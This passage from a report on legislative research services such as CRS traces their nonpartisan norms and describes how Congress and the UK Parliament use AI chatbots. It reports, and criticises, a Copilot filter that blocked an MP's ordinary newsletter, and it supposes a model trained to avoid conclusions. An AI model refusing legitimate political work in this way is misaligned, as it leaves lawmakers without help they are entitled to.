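# Design principles for AI assistants used in lawmaking, drawn from nonpartisan legislative research services

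## What do nonpartisan legislative research services do?

A legislative research service is an office inside a legislature that supplies research to members of every party on request. Its staff explain existing law, work out what a bill would change, find statistics and compare possible policies. Such services are normally nonpartisan, meaning that they serve all parties on equal terms. The best documented is the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a department of the Library of Congress that works for both chambers of the US Congress. The Library of Congress describes CRS as "shared staff" for committees and members. A first-term member of the minority party can call on the same tax economist as the chair of a powerful committee.

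Lawmakers and their aides now ask AI models many of the same questions they ask legislative research services. These services have spent decades working out, and arguing over, how to answer politicians without taking sides, so their practice is a sensible place to look for rules that an AI system in that role should follow.

### Why legislatures wanted their own experts

The department that runs a government programme has most of the knowledge about how it works. In an account of its own role, the Congressional Research Service (2011) pointed out that the US executive branch had more than 2.75 million employees, while Congress's support agencies had about 4,000. An executive that controlled what Congress knew could dominate Congress in practice, whatever the Constitution provided.

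Members made the same complaint about science in the 1960s, and *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), quotes several of them. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith from the executive. Senator Edward Bartlett worried that committees were taking expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. Lobbyists pose the same problem because they may know a subject better than anyone else in the room and also stand to gain from the vote. A research service is meant to know enough to check both, while having, in CRS's words, "no interest in affecting the Member's decisions".

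How much legislators need a research service depends on the constitution. In a parliamentary system, the government normally commands a majority in the lower house, and ministers and majority members mostly cooperate. Members of Congress win their own primaries, owe less to their party and decide for themselves which bills to sponsor, so each of them needs a source of analysis. CRS warned that its model "might not prosper if reproduced without change" elsewhere. In a parliament, opposition members and backbenchers presumably gain most from a research service, because they have no ministry to ask.

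### The CRS mandate from 1914 to 1970

CRS began as a small reference desk. Mazanec (2014), then its director, traced it in *Statement of Mary B. Mazanec* to an appropriations bill of 16 July 1914 that gave the Librarian of Congress money to hire people to prepare indexes, digests and compilations of law. Senator Robert LaFollette and Representative John Nelson, both of Wisconsin, had pushed for a service modeled on reference offices in New York and their own state. The new Legislative Reference Service mainly sent members facts, publications and research done by others.

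Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar who worked at CRS from 1970 to 2006, told a House committee that the standing of Congress had sunk during the 1930s and the Second World War, and that the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 was an attempt to restore it (*Statement by Louis Fisher*, 2019). The act gave the reference service a permanent legal basis and a harder task, the "analysis, appraisal, and evaluation" of legislative proposals "without partisan bias". It also provided for senior specialists in fields such as taxation and international affairs, with a grade at least as high as that of the executive branch's top researchers without supervisory duties. Congress evidently wanted people who could argue with the executive's experts as equals.

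The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 turned the reference service into CRS. A Senate report of the time, which Fisher quotes, expected "more creative effort than the mere acquisition, storage and retrieval of data". The duties now stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*. When a committee asks, CRS must help it analyse proposals so that the committee can:

- determine "the advisability of enacting such proposals";
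- estimate the probable results of the proposals and of alternatives to them;
- evaluate other methods of reaching the same results.

Individual members of Congress are entitled to research and information from the Congressional Research Service (CRS) for their legislative and representative work, and to a short memorandum on the purpose and effect of any measure on which a committee has announced hearings. CRS also summarises public bills introduced in either chamber, whether or not they reach a vote. At the start of each Congress, it must give every committee a list of programmes about to expire and a list of subjects worth studying. The Librarian of Congress must allow CRS "complete research independence" and appoint its staff without regard to political affiliation.

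Helping a committee determine a bill's "advisability" comes close to telling it how to vote, yet CRS says it makes no policy recommendations. An analyst can help without recommending by supplying the findings on which a judgement rests and leaving the judgement to the members. CRS managers and analysts have disagreed about where analysis becomes recommendation, most bitterly after the managers adopted a policy of "neutrality" in 2004.

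CRS has about 400 policy analysts and attorneys, according to the congressional information site Legis1, and about 200 administrative and support staff, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Research Service*. In fiscal 2023 they answered more than 76,000 requests, prepared nearly 1,200 new products and updated over 1,800 existing ones, the director told appropriators in *Statement of Robert Randolph Newlen* (Newlen, 2024). In fiscal 2024 CRS produced 75,000 custom responses, 6,500 bill summaries and 2,500 confidential memos, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. That is one memo for every thirty responses, so most of the work must be shorter answers. The newsletter also fairly criticizes such counts for measuring how busy CRS is but giving very little evidence of whether its answers help.

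### From request to memo

Suppose a House member's aide has a week to prepare the member for a hearing on a federal disaster aid bill. The aide can contact a specialist at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) directly, phone the main line or use an online portal, which takes requests at any hour and routes them to experts on weekdays, according to *CRS Services to District and State Offices* (2024). Since 2023, CRS has handled requests through an application called Minerva. The director may sort requests into classes so that a committee's long project and a member's quick question don't have to wait in the same queue.

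The specialist who takes the request may phone the aide to settle what the member needs and by when. CRS rarely does fieldwork, so the specialist relies on statutes, databases, published studies and whatever agencies will provide, which can be slow to arrive. CRS has to ask for agency documents when answering an ordinary member's question, because it can legally demand them only when a committee authorises it to act as the committee's agent. One foreign-affairs provision, the U.S. Code's *Responsiveness to Congressional Research Service inquiries and Congressional Budget Office inquiries*, sets deadlines of 14 days for a first substantive reply and 90 days for a complete one, both too long for an aide with a hearing next week. In 2024 Newlen asked Congress to improve CRS's access to executive branch information.

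In the memo, CRS may lay out different ways of dealing with the problem and weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each. If the member already supports the bill, CRS can also help her develop arguments for it and prepare for likely criticisms.

Before the Congressional Research Service (CRS) releases a product, peers, supervisors, division management and a central Review Office review the draft, according to 2019 testimony from the CRS staff union quoted in First Branch Forecast. The union was complaining that review was over-cautious, and its list describes draft products in general. A memo due the same afternoon may well have fewer reviewers.

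CRS then sends the memo only to the office that asked for it. The member can quote it, publish it or leave it unused. General reports are distributed more widely, and under a 2018 law the Library of Congress posts the nonconfidential ones on a public website. If an opponent of the disaster bill calls the same analyst the next morning, the opponent is entitled to the same quality of help and should not learn that anyone else asked first.

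### Five values, and a conflict between them

Karen Donfried, the director of CRS since 2024, described the service's five core values at a June 2026 hearing, according to extracts published by the Committee on House Administration. CRS promises that its work will be nonpartisan, objective, authoritative, confidential and timely. Nonpartisanship concerns whom the analyst serves, while objectivity means that the content should follow the evidence even where it suits one party. Authoritative work rests on expertise and on sources the reader can check. On confidentiality, Donfried told the members, "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS." Timeliness means meeting the office's deadline, because an answer is useless after the vote.

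In 2011 CRS listed six requirements, including accuracy and balance. The current list has five and names neither. Balance is the more interesting omission, because a report can give two positions equal space and still mislead if the evidence for one is much weaker.

Donfried acknowledged that the values conflict with one another, and gave speed and authority as an example. When an office wants a memo with full citations in very little time, CRS may phone the aide, say that it might not manage the memo, and ask what the member most urgently needs to know. The office then gets an answer on time that is narrower in scope but still has to be accurate.

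Critics think CRS often settles the conflict the other way. *Mix and Match*, the First Branch Forecast newsletter's report on the same hearing, described analysts waiting hours, days or even weeks for the Government Publishing Office to issue a document that a committee had already posted. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, starts from any official copy it can find. On this account, some of the delay at CRS comes from a narrow idea of which source is authoritative, and the delay adds little to accuracy.

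### Other services, other choices

CRS is one of several designs for a legislative research service. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972, studied what new technologies could do, their likely effects and the possible policy responses. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress cut off its funding in 1995.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates federal programmes for Congress and, unlike CRS, regularly recommends changes. Since 2002, it has also assessed technologies at Congress's direction. It had produced 16 of these assessments by 2019, when it opened a science and technology office.

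In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons Library answers questions from members of Parliament and their staff in confidence. It also publishes briefings on bills and policy subjects, which anyone can read. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both houses and is best known for short briefings on scientific subjects, which outside experts review before publication. First Branch Forecast calls POST the "gold standard" in openness and engagement with outsiders.

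The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) works for members and committees of the European Parliament, across many languages and national parties. It publishes its reports, holds online briefings and has an app. The research services of the German Bundestag, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, write papers on legal and policy questions at the request of individual members. The Bundestag now posts many of these papers on its website, whereas the US Congressional Research Service (CRS) keeps its memos to individual members confidential.

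### How an AI assistant differs from an analyst

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. In this report, an assistant is an AI system of this kind that answers research questions for lawmakers or their staff.

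Because of how a model produces text, it can state a falsehood or invent a source and present it as fact, an error called hallucination. An invented court case has a plausible name, date and page number, and looks just like a real one. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches relevant documents, such as the text of a bill and the statute it amends, and gives them to the model to answer from. This helps a good deal, and a reader can check the answer against the documents. But the software may still fetch an outdated version, and the model may misread the right one.

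Donfried's compromise depends on a link between speed and scope, and an AI assistant breaks that link. It can return a long memo with footnotes within minutes, so length and footnotes no longer show that anyone spent time on the question.

Scale also matters to the design of an AI assistant, because one model can answer every office at once. An analyst who misunderstands a statute misleads only the offices that asked, and a colleague may catch the mistake. If hundreds of offices use the same model, the same misreading or political slant can reach all of them in a day, and they will not discover it by comparing answers.

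The other difference is that an assistant's answer may reach a lawmaker without review. Donfried told the committee that a "highly skilled human in the loop" remained crucial, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). CRS staff had rejected nearly all the bill summaries that AI models wrote in a fiscal 2024 trial. An aide who uses a chatbot has no Review Office to check its answer, so whether anyone does depends on her and the time she has. In the week of the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to explain an amendment summary that had gone to the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it, and she said that most staff use AI.

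## How do legislatures use AI for research today?

Lawmakers' offices mostly do research with the same general chatbots the public uses: Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Aides ask them for facts, bill summaries, hearing questions and draft amendments. Legislative research services have adopted AI more slowly. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) in Washington and the House of Commons Library in London are still mostly running trials.

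The US Congress is the best documented case, although both chambers keep their AI policies private. Outsiders rely on leaked memos, interviews and the work of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff and has read both chambers' internal guidelines.

### What the House and the Senate allow

House staff may use Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The House adopted its AI policy in September 2024, and The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* gives POPVOX Foundation's account of it. The policy sorts uses into three groups:

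- Aides may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information and no major decision.
- A manager must approve more sophisticated uses, such as writing to constituents or drafting a member's talking points.
- Nobody may use AI to make deepfakes, or give it a constituent's personal information while handling that person's case.

*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the banned uses also include personnel decisions and finalising legislation. Aides may still use a model to draft a bill.

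The House has since pushed for wider use. Its rules for the Congress that began in January 2025, quoted in POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, call for AI tools to support "efficient legislative drafting, analysis, and comparative assessments of legislative texts". That summer the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and offices could sign up for them from January 2026. People familiar with the House's operations told the Washington Post that one motive was to keep pace with the executive branch, which is also why Congress first wanted its own experts.

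By August 2026, about half the licences were in use, and the House had extended the deal. The unused licences are only weak evidence that aides avoid AI, because offices can pay for other chatbots. One former senior House aide said his office subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude.

The Senate began more cautiously. In 2023 it allowed ChatGPT and the chatbots Google and Microsoft then offered, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In October 2025 it set up two tiers of approval, one for tools that handle non-sensitive data and one for those that handle official Senate data. In March 2026 Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT became the first tools approved for official Senate data.

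The Senate's chief information officer announced the approvals in a memo, which 404 Media published in full in *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. Every Senate employee gets Copilot Chat and a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The memo lists "conducting research and analysis" among the routine tasks Copilot can help with, along with editing documents and preparing briefing material.

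Copilot Chat cannot search Senate drives, email or shared folders by itself, so an aide has to paste in any Senate material it should use. This protects the office's files, but a bill summary will be out of date if the aide pastes in an old version.

Claude is not approved in the Senate, according to *Can Congress Use AI*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A House aide and a Senate aide negotiating over the same bill may therefore be unable to ask the same model the same question.

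Neither chamber publishes its list of approved tools or explains how it approves them. Aubrey Wilson, who directs government innovation at POPVOX Foundation, told FedScoop that this makes it hard to hold the chambers accountable or to compare them with executive agencies, which publish much more. Congress has asked its support agencies to be more open. In a series of reports on AI that began in 2023, the Committee on House Administration asked several of them for monthly updates on their inventories of AI uses and on whether they had published those inventories online.

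Spending records don't show whether the Senate uses AI tools. POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan*, which the company ran on official payment data up to March 2026, found no Senate payments that named OpenAI, Anthropic, Copilot or several other AI suppliers. POPVOX cautioned that the Senate might still be using the tools, since some of the available data were aggregated. Free licences from a central office would also not appear in an individual senator's accounts.

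### What aides and members ask

An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna copied text out of a chatbot window and pasted it into the public record as the summary of an amendment. The amendment was one of hundreds that members proposed to the annual defence bill in the summer of 2026. The summary included the words "Claude responded", preceded by a sentence fragment, a reference to an earlier bill and the time 11:25 AM. The words before the time were presumably the end of the aide's request to the chatbot.

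Luna, a Florida Republican, told the Washington Post that her aide preferred Claude, that she liked Grok better and that there was nothing illegal about using AI for a summary. The Philadelphia Inquirer explained that the aide had not broken House rules either. People noticed the mistake because it was visible on the page. If the aide had deleted one line, a summary that misdescribed the amendment would have looked just like an accurate one.

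Other members described uses much closer to what a research service does. While working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information. Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct," he said, but he thought the answers put him on the right path. CRS specialists could have answered any of these questions, though probably not on the spot during a drive.

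Committee staff use chatbots too. One Republican aide writes appropriations amendments with Copilot, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. Choosing witnesses is more delicate than looking up a number because it determines which evidence the committee will hear. If a model tended to suggest experts from one side, someone reading a single list of names probably wouldn't notice.

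Many aides know that AI tools sometimes make up bills. Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana, estimates that AI saves her three or four hours a week. She uses Claude to find local reporters and their contact details, but she writes to them herself and won't use Claude for anything in Fields's name. Broome set these limits herself, and other aides may have set very different ones.

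It is unclear how common these uses are. In 2024 FedScoop found some offices experimenting with AI but no widespread adoption. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides for its investigation, which is enough to show a range of uses but not how common they are. Luna's remark that most staff use AI is one member's impression, though no one in the reporting seems to have found it surprising.

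### Approved tools and informal use

Some of this use falls outside what the chambers have approved. Luna named Grok among the chatbots that staff use, but it is not on either chamber's reported list of approved tools. Another Republican aide uploaded years of text messages and his phone contacts to his own Claude account to create a record of his dealings with reporters. Claude is on the House list, but the House does not supply or secure personal accounts. The aide knew that constituent data was off limits but admitted that he didn't know all the other rules.

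Most of the staff the Post interviewed said they didn't know the rules. A former senior House aide described his office's practice as "a free-for-all". In theory, a House employee who breaks the rules can lose access to AI tools or be fired, and may even face a fine or prison. But nobody the Post asked could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. Enforcement depends largely on aides reporting their colleagues or themselves.

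Training has lagged behind access. Wilson told House appropriators in 2026 that aides in every session she teaches on Capitol Hill report feeling behind and unsure of what is permitted (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Microsoft started training House staff on Copilot only in February 2026, and the House's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or budget. Wilson was asking for $1 million to set up a training office, so she had a reason to stress the problem, but the Post's interviews support her account.

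Part of the confusion is deliberate. According to AEI, the IT offices don't want to tell members how to use the tools because they want each member to decide what their own staff may do. This respects members' freedom to run their offices largely as they like, but it also leaves junior staff to write their own AI policies.

Slow approval may push aides towards unapproved tools, since an aide can open a personal account in a few minutes. Wilson testified that the House puts every product through the same security review regardless of risk, that reviews of more than a year are not uncommon, and that some suppliers never get a formal reply. Wilson proposed a faster route for low-risk products and a full review for those that need sensitive data.

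Many state legislatures have no rules on AI use. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. Lawmakers there have no full-time staff, so she has to catch a chatbot's poor answers herself, while a member of Congress has aides who might catch them.

### Tools that offices build themselves

A few offices have gone beyond asking a chatbot questions. The team of Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, built a tool that summarises newly introduced bills, sets out parliamentary considerations, recommends strategies for the House floor and drafts a regulatory impact statement. At the June 2026 hearing on CRS and AI, Bryan Steil, who chairs the Committee on House Administration, said that an analysis cost less than a dollar to run and called the tool "early proof" that AI can help members with oversight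 and legislative analysis.

The price shows that a single office can afford such a tool, but Steil gave no figures on the summaries' accuracy. Bills are hard to summarise, and in CRS's own trial, staff accepted fewer than 3% of the summaries that AI models wrote. Self's staff may be content with a rougher summary than CRS would publish, particularly for a first look at a bill they would otherwise not read.

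Self's tool also writes both bill summaries, which should read the same whoever asks for them, and floor strategies, which depend on what the member wants to happen. CRS keeps these two kinds of work apart. A member's own staff can reasonably produce both, but if one system writes them in a single run, the aide should check that the summary isn't slanted to fit the strategy, for instance by leaving out a provision that makes the bill harder to oppose.

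Other offices are building tools for persuasion. One Democratic aide said his office was exploring whether a model given his boss's past statements could write in the lawmaker's voice. A Republican press secretary whose office has stricter limits complained that those limits give other offices an unfair advantage. Her complaint suggests that competition will lead offices to relax their voluntary limits, at least for op-eds and speeches. The same could happen with research if one side's aides bring a new AI-written analysis to every markup.

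The next step is the AI agent, a system that carries out a series of tasks by itself, such as searching many sources and then writing a memo. By May 2026 no parliament had formally approved agents for internal use, according to the newsletter Keeping Pace, although lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using them to deal with Congress. The UK Parliament had by then piloted several tools it called agents, but most only answered questions from a fixed set of documents.

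### What the UK Parliament has tried

The UK Parliament has been unusually frank about its results with AI. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026) describes successes and failures. Sarah Davies, who as Clerk Assistant is a senior official of the House of Commons, presented it to an international meeting of parliamentary officials in Istanbul.

One project began because the Table Office, which checks that MPs' written questions to ministers follow the rules, was receiving more than 500 questions on some days, compared with a historical average of about 300. Developers spent several months on a tool to edit the questions automatically, but made more progress on a by-product, a semantic search that finds text with a similar meaning even when the wording differs. The search made duplicate questions much easier to spot.

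The Table Office eventually set the editing tool aside and, as an emergency measure, reduced the number of rules it applied to questions. The search saved some staff time, but accounts of how much varied. Davies noticed that people involved in many other projects also disagreed about what a tool had achieved. A parliament that hears only the developers' account may buy more of a tool that its staff have quietly stopped using.

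Several of the other trials concern research directly:

- Staff of the House of Lords built a prototype that summarises the written evidence that people send to select committees. Davies judged that it had shown potential, and committees were to test it next.
- The Commons Library tried a Copilot agent that searches and analyses the documents on its internal site. It gave "promising results with minimal set up".
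- The Library has also written guidance for its researchers on prompts, and is testing ways to help produce papers without introducing bias or errors.
- With the AI company Faculty, Parliament's digital staff showed in December 2025 that they could connect AI tools to parliamentary data through a common standard, so that a model could search the record of debates.

These reports are encouraging, but Davies gave no error rates. A fluent summary of 300 submissions to a committee could still omit the one that disagreed with the rest, and only someone who had read the submissions would notice. The Lords team's plan to test the prototype with working committees is therefore the right next step.

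The trials outside research had mixed results. An agent that answered questions about the staff handbook worked, with people checking its answers. A first attempt to help call handlers with Copilot faltered when Copilot began replying in French for no apparent reason. A purpose-built agent did better. Another agent, meant to sort an MP's email and draft replies, never went live because it was too costly and complex, and staff were rebuilding it with a much cheaper tool.

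Parliament also paused the full rollout of Copilot after staff found that it might show users documents they were not meant to see. Officials still hope to have 1,000 active users by April 2027 and are agreeing on criteria for judging value for money and productivity.

### What the rules require

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in December 2024. The overview, *The role of AI in parliaments*, lists possible uses including finding patterns in legislation, comparing a draft with existing law, identifying experts and estimating the impact of a bill. The IPU acknowledged that only a few parliaments were developing such tools and that many uses were untested or being piloted.

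The IPU's overview recommends that parliaments uphold democratic principles throughout and choose the uses of AI that suit their own culture and resources. This advice is reasonable given that the IPU's members range from large, wealthy parliaments to very small ones, but it gives no threshold for an official deciding whether a bill-comparison tool is good enough to buy. The overview also treats comparing two texts and forecasting a bill's consequences alike, although a clerk can check a comparison line by line and nobody can check a forecast until years after the vote.

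The rules closer to daily work are more specific about human review. The House requires a manager to approve talking points and constituent letters, and a person to finish any legislation. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wrote a stricter policy with her staff. Her aides may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. They must take training, and her office does unannounced spot checks.

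Neither policy, as reported, defines how thorough the review has to be. A manager can approve talking points after reading them for tone, without opening any of the sources. Slotkin's spot checks at least make someone responsible for looking, although that person would struggle to tell a lightly edited AI draft from an aide's own work. A more useful rule for research would specify what the reviewer has to do, such as finding each quoted provision in the current text of the law.

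Disclosure is the weakest part of the congressional rules. Luna's aide could have filed a summary written entirely by Claude without telling anyone. Members have always put their names to words that aides wrote, which is a reasonable defence for not disclosing AI use in a speech. It is a weaker defence for a factual summary, because colleagues who rely on the summary need to know whether anyone compared it with the amendment. If most offices use AI, a note of what a person checked would be more useful than a label stating only that AI was involved.

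Legislatures currently rely largely on a software filter to keep AI assistants fair to the parties. Copilot refuses to write content that criticises parties, politicians or political groups, which The Philadelphia Inquirer described as a major guardrail on the House's licences. Davies reported that the same kind of filter blocked an MP in London from using Copilot to write a newsletter, and that Parliament's digital staff took up the problem with Microsoft.

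The London view of the filter seems closer to right for a research tool. Legislators criticise each other's policies as part of their job, and an opposition member is entitled to ask for the strongest objections to a government bill. A filter that reacts to political language may block that request, yet it would let through a polite memo on rent control that left out the best evidence for one side. Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, worried at the June hearing that chatbots might give partisan answers, and refusing to write attack lines does not prevent that.

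Davies instead offered eight questions for digital staff, users and a manager to answer together before a project begins. They cover what problem the tool should solve, whether a change of process would solve it instead, who will lead, how the project might end and where people might disagree. The Table Office's experience shows the value of asking about a change of process. The questions would help a parliament avoid a bad project, and they allow for technical assessments, but they set no standard for accuracy or political balance.

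### Research services and members' offices

CRS already uses AI to write code for graphics and to analyse public comments on proposed regulations. Its director, Donfried, told the June hearing that CRS planned to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. She asked for a recurring $1.6 million to hire five data scientists and AI developers and to obtain a more specialised, confidential model, according to FedScoop.

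Aides can already use AI for much of that list. While CRS plans its tests, a House aide can ask Claude what a bill would do and put the answer in a briefing the same morning. A CRS analyst who asked Claude the same question would have to put the answer through the service's usual review first.

Wilson argued that CRS had become too cautious about AI. The acting Librarian of Congress had told appropriators in March that CRS could not tolerate a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard today, and that insisting on it would leave an expensive platform unused. She suggested giving each agency a small one-year fund, including $100,000 for CRS, so that its subject experts could compare at least two products on real work.

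She is right that a strict standard at CRS does little to protect Congress if aides go elsewhere for a quicker answer. But a looser standard is also dangerous. Aides have some reason to doubt an answer from a chatbot, and many evidently do. If CRS gave the same answer, it would reach offices that have learned over decades not to check CRS's work.

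## Should the assistant reach conclusions or only report both sides?

An AI assistant for lawmakers should state a conclusion when the evidence or the law supports one, make clear how firm it is, and leave choices between values to the lawmaker. Managers and staff at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) have argued for decades over whether human analysts may do the same. Under the managers' rule, which came to be known as neutrality, an analyst reports the competing positions without taking one. Its critics defended objectivity, which means stating the conclusion the evidence supports, whichever party that helps.

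### The 1945 hearing

The disagreement is older than CRS. Fisher's 2019 statement quotes a 1945 exchange in which two Library of Congress officials told a joint committee about the senior specialists they hoped to hire. Ernest Griffith, who ran the Legislative Reference Service, promised that the specialists would not give advice. They would write studies "without bias and without recommendations", and would list several possible recommendations if a member asked.

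Luther Evans, the chief assistant librarian, contradicted Griffith in front of the committee. Evans said the Library had already agreed that the specialists would give expert opinions, and he compared a specialist to a physician making a diagnosis. Griffith then accepted that a specialist could tell members, "In my opinion, it would be thus and so," and give the reasons.

Evans's comparison is compatible with most of Griffith's promise. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is probably harmless has reached a conclusion, but she hasn't decided whether the patient should have surgery, which also depends on how the patient feels about the risk.

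### Fisher's work before 2004

Louis Fisher worked at CRS for 33 years before anyone there told him to be neutral. In the early 1970s, President Nixon was refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated, a practice called impoundment. Fisher considered this unconstitutional. Senator Sam Ervin had Fisher sit beside him while his committee worked on a bill to stop impoundment. Ervin read each proposed amendment without comment and passed it to Fisher, who told him whether it strengthened or weakened Congress's control and suggested changes.

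Fisher was doing several different jobs in his work on impoundment, and not all of them support his claim that nobody wanted him to be neutral. He reached a legal conclusion about impoundment. He gave Ervin technical help towards a goal Ervin had chosen, and he could in principle have given the president's defenders the same help. He also published a newspaper article attacking the administration's arguments, which is harder to reconcile with serving both parties equally. An AI assistant can give legal conclusions and technical help without campaigning in public.

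In a better example, from a 1985 hearing, Fisher testified that a deficit-control bill unconstitutionally gave enforcement powers to officials of the legislative branch. Representative Thomas Kindness, a Republican, suggested that Fisher had written his testimony to satisfy the committee's chairman. Fisher replied that if Kindness had made the request, "the result would have been the same". The Supreme Court struck down the delegation of power the following year. Fisher's reply suggests a good test of objectivity, which a legislature can apply to an AI assistant by asking it the same question on behalf of each side and comparing the answers.

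### The director's statement of January 2004

In 2003 Fisher published a journal article that criticised both the Bush administration and Congress over the decision to invade Iraq. A Washington Post columnist drew on it, and Representative Henry Hyde, chair of the House International Relations Committee, wrote to the Post to complain. Hyde's staff told Fisher that they objected to the column but not to his article. But a CRS legal adviser told Fisher that he had broken the policy of "neutrality", and the CRS director, Daniel Mulhollan, admonished him in writing.

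On the same day, 23 January 2004, Mulhollan issued a statement to all staff. An edited version survives as the Congressional Research Service's *Outside Speaking and Writing* (2004). Mulhollan feared that CRS could not serve Congress if it even appeared to have its own agenda, or if members thought an analyst was too set in his views to trust. An analyst's known position might make the whole service "suspect" to people who disagreed. He said staff should err on the side of caution because almost anything they wrote could be controversial, especially on the subjects they covered for Congress.

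This argument is serious, because a senator may stop calling an analyst who has attacked her position in a newspaper, however fair his memos are. But the policy covers what staff say and write outside work, and the word "neutrality" does not appear in the edited version. Fisher maintains that managers also applied the new standard to research for Congress.

Fisher replied on 31 January with a memo, *CRS Standards for Analysis* (2004), which contrasted the new instructions with earlier guidance that analysts should take a position when necessary. *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that published many CRS documents, quotes parts of the memo. Fisher agreed that the work had to be nonpartisan, but he thought that an emphasis on neutrality and balance left "little room for careful, expert analysis". The complaints he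 knew of from Congress and colleagues were that CRS reports rambled and reached no conclusion.

In *Outside Writing, Lecturing Activities by CRS Staff* (2004), the CRS staff union, CREA, argued that an analyst who fairly weighs competing explanations and then reaches a conclusion is still objective, because objectivity describes the method. The union also quoted a 1996 CRS handbook that warned against "bias by omission", which could include leaving out which side has the better evidence.

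### The disputes from 2006 to 2019

In January 2006, CRS analysts wrote two memos on the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first found that the programme "does not seem to be as well-grounded" in law as the administration contended. The second found that briefing only eight members of Congress appeared inconsistent with the law. Representative Pete Hoekstra, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, accused CRS of bias and asked Mulhollan for immediate action.

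CRS did not discipline the people who wrote the memos, and their colleagues considered the work exemplary, according to a court declaration by the former analyst Richard Grimmett quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*. So CRS could still deliver an unwelcome legal conclusion two years after Mulhollan's statement. Despite the cautious wording, Hoekstra was angry at CRS and some newspapers overstated the findings.

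Fisher fared worse. His supervisor rebuked him for a lack of judgment, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Expert on Congress's Power Claims He Was Muzzled for Faulting Bush*, and Fisher answered with a long, angry memo. Mulhollan then ordered him to apologise for calling the agency's policy "incoherent", according to McArdle (2006), *CRS Senior Specialist Under Fire for Criticizing Agency*. In March the Library of Congress moved Fisher to its law library. He says he was free to give his opinions there and that committees kept asking for them.

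The managers had some reason to be nervous, because CRS was appearing in the news much more often. The Federation of American Scientists' *CRS Director Moves to Restrict Analysts’ Media Contacts* reports that citations of CRS in one news database rose from 2,076 in 2004 to 4,179 in 2006.

In 2009 Mulhollan fired Morris Davis, a CRS division chief and former Guantanamo prosecutor, for criticising the Obama administration's detainee policy in The Wall Street Journal. The Library's general counsel said staff had to avoid conduct that would undermine the appearance of objectivity. Grimmett, supporting Davis in court, said there was no fully neutral way to address a contested policy. In his experience, nearly all complaints about CRS work came from people whose views the analysis did not support. The Davis case is about what a civil servant may publish in his own name, so it matters less for an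 AI assistant, which has no private life. But an assistant that volunteered political opinions could still lose members' trust by appearing less objective.

The caution also affected the reports. Kevin Kosar, a former analyst quoted by First Branch Forecast, recalled that for a time managers told analysts not to end reports with a section called "conclusion". In January 2018 a group of staff warned managers in a memorandum that CRS seemed to avoid conclusions on controversial topics and to avoid a few topics almost entirely. The R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service* quotes the memorandum.

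The union told a House committee in 2019 that managers' fear of members' objections had sometimes overridden analysts' judgement. First Branch Forecast's *Forecast for June 24, 2019* (2019) quotes the union's testimony that authors had noticed and were scaling back ambitious work on their own. In the hearing record, the Committee on House Administration's *Oversight of the Congressional Research Service* (2020), the union's president, Susan Thaul, says she had once been told that she could describe a programme but not discuss other ways to organise it, because that was too controversial.

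Mary Mazanec, then the director, answered that CRS strove for objectivity, not neutrality. Analysts were supposed to analyse, but not to recommend or advocate. In principle, CRS therefore agreed with the critics of neutrality. Most of the evidence that little changed in practice comes from staff with grievances, but their accounts are consistent over fifteen years. A written rule evidently does little good if analysts expect trouble for following it. A developer who treated every partisan complaint as evidence of an error would presumably train a model to be similarly timid about reaching conclusions.

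### What the Hungerford report measured

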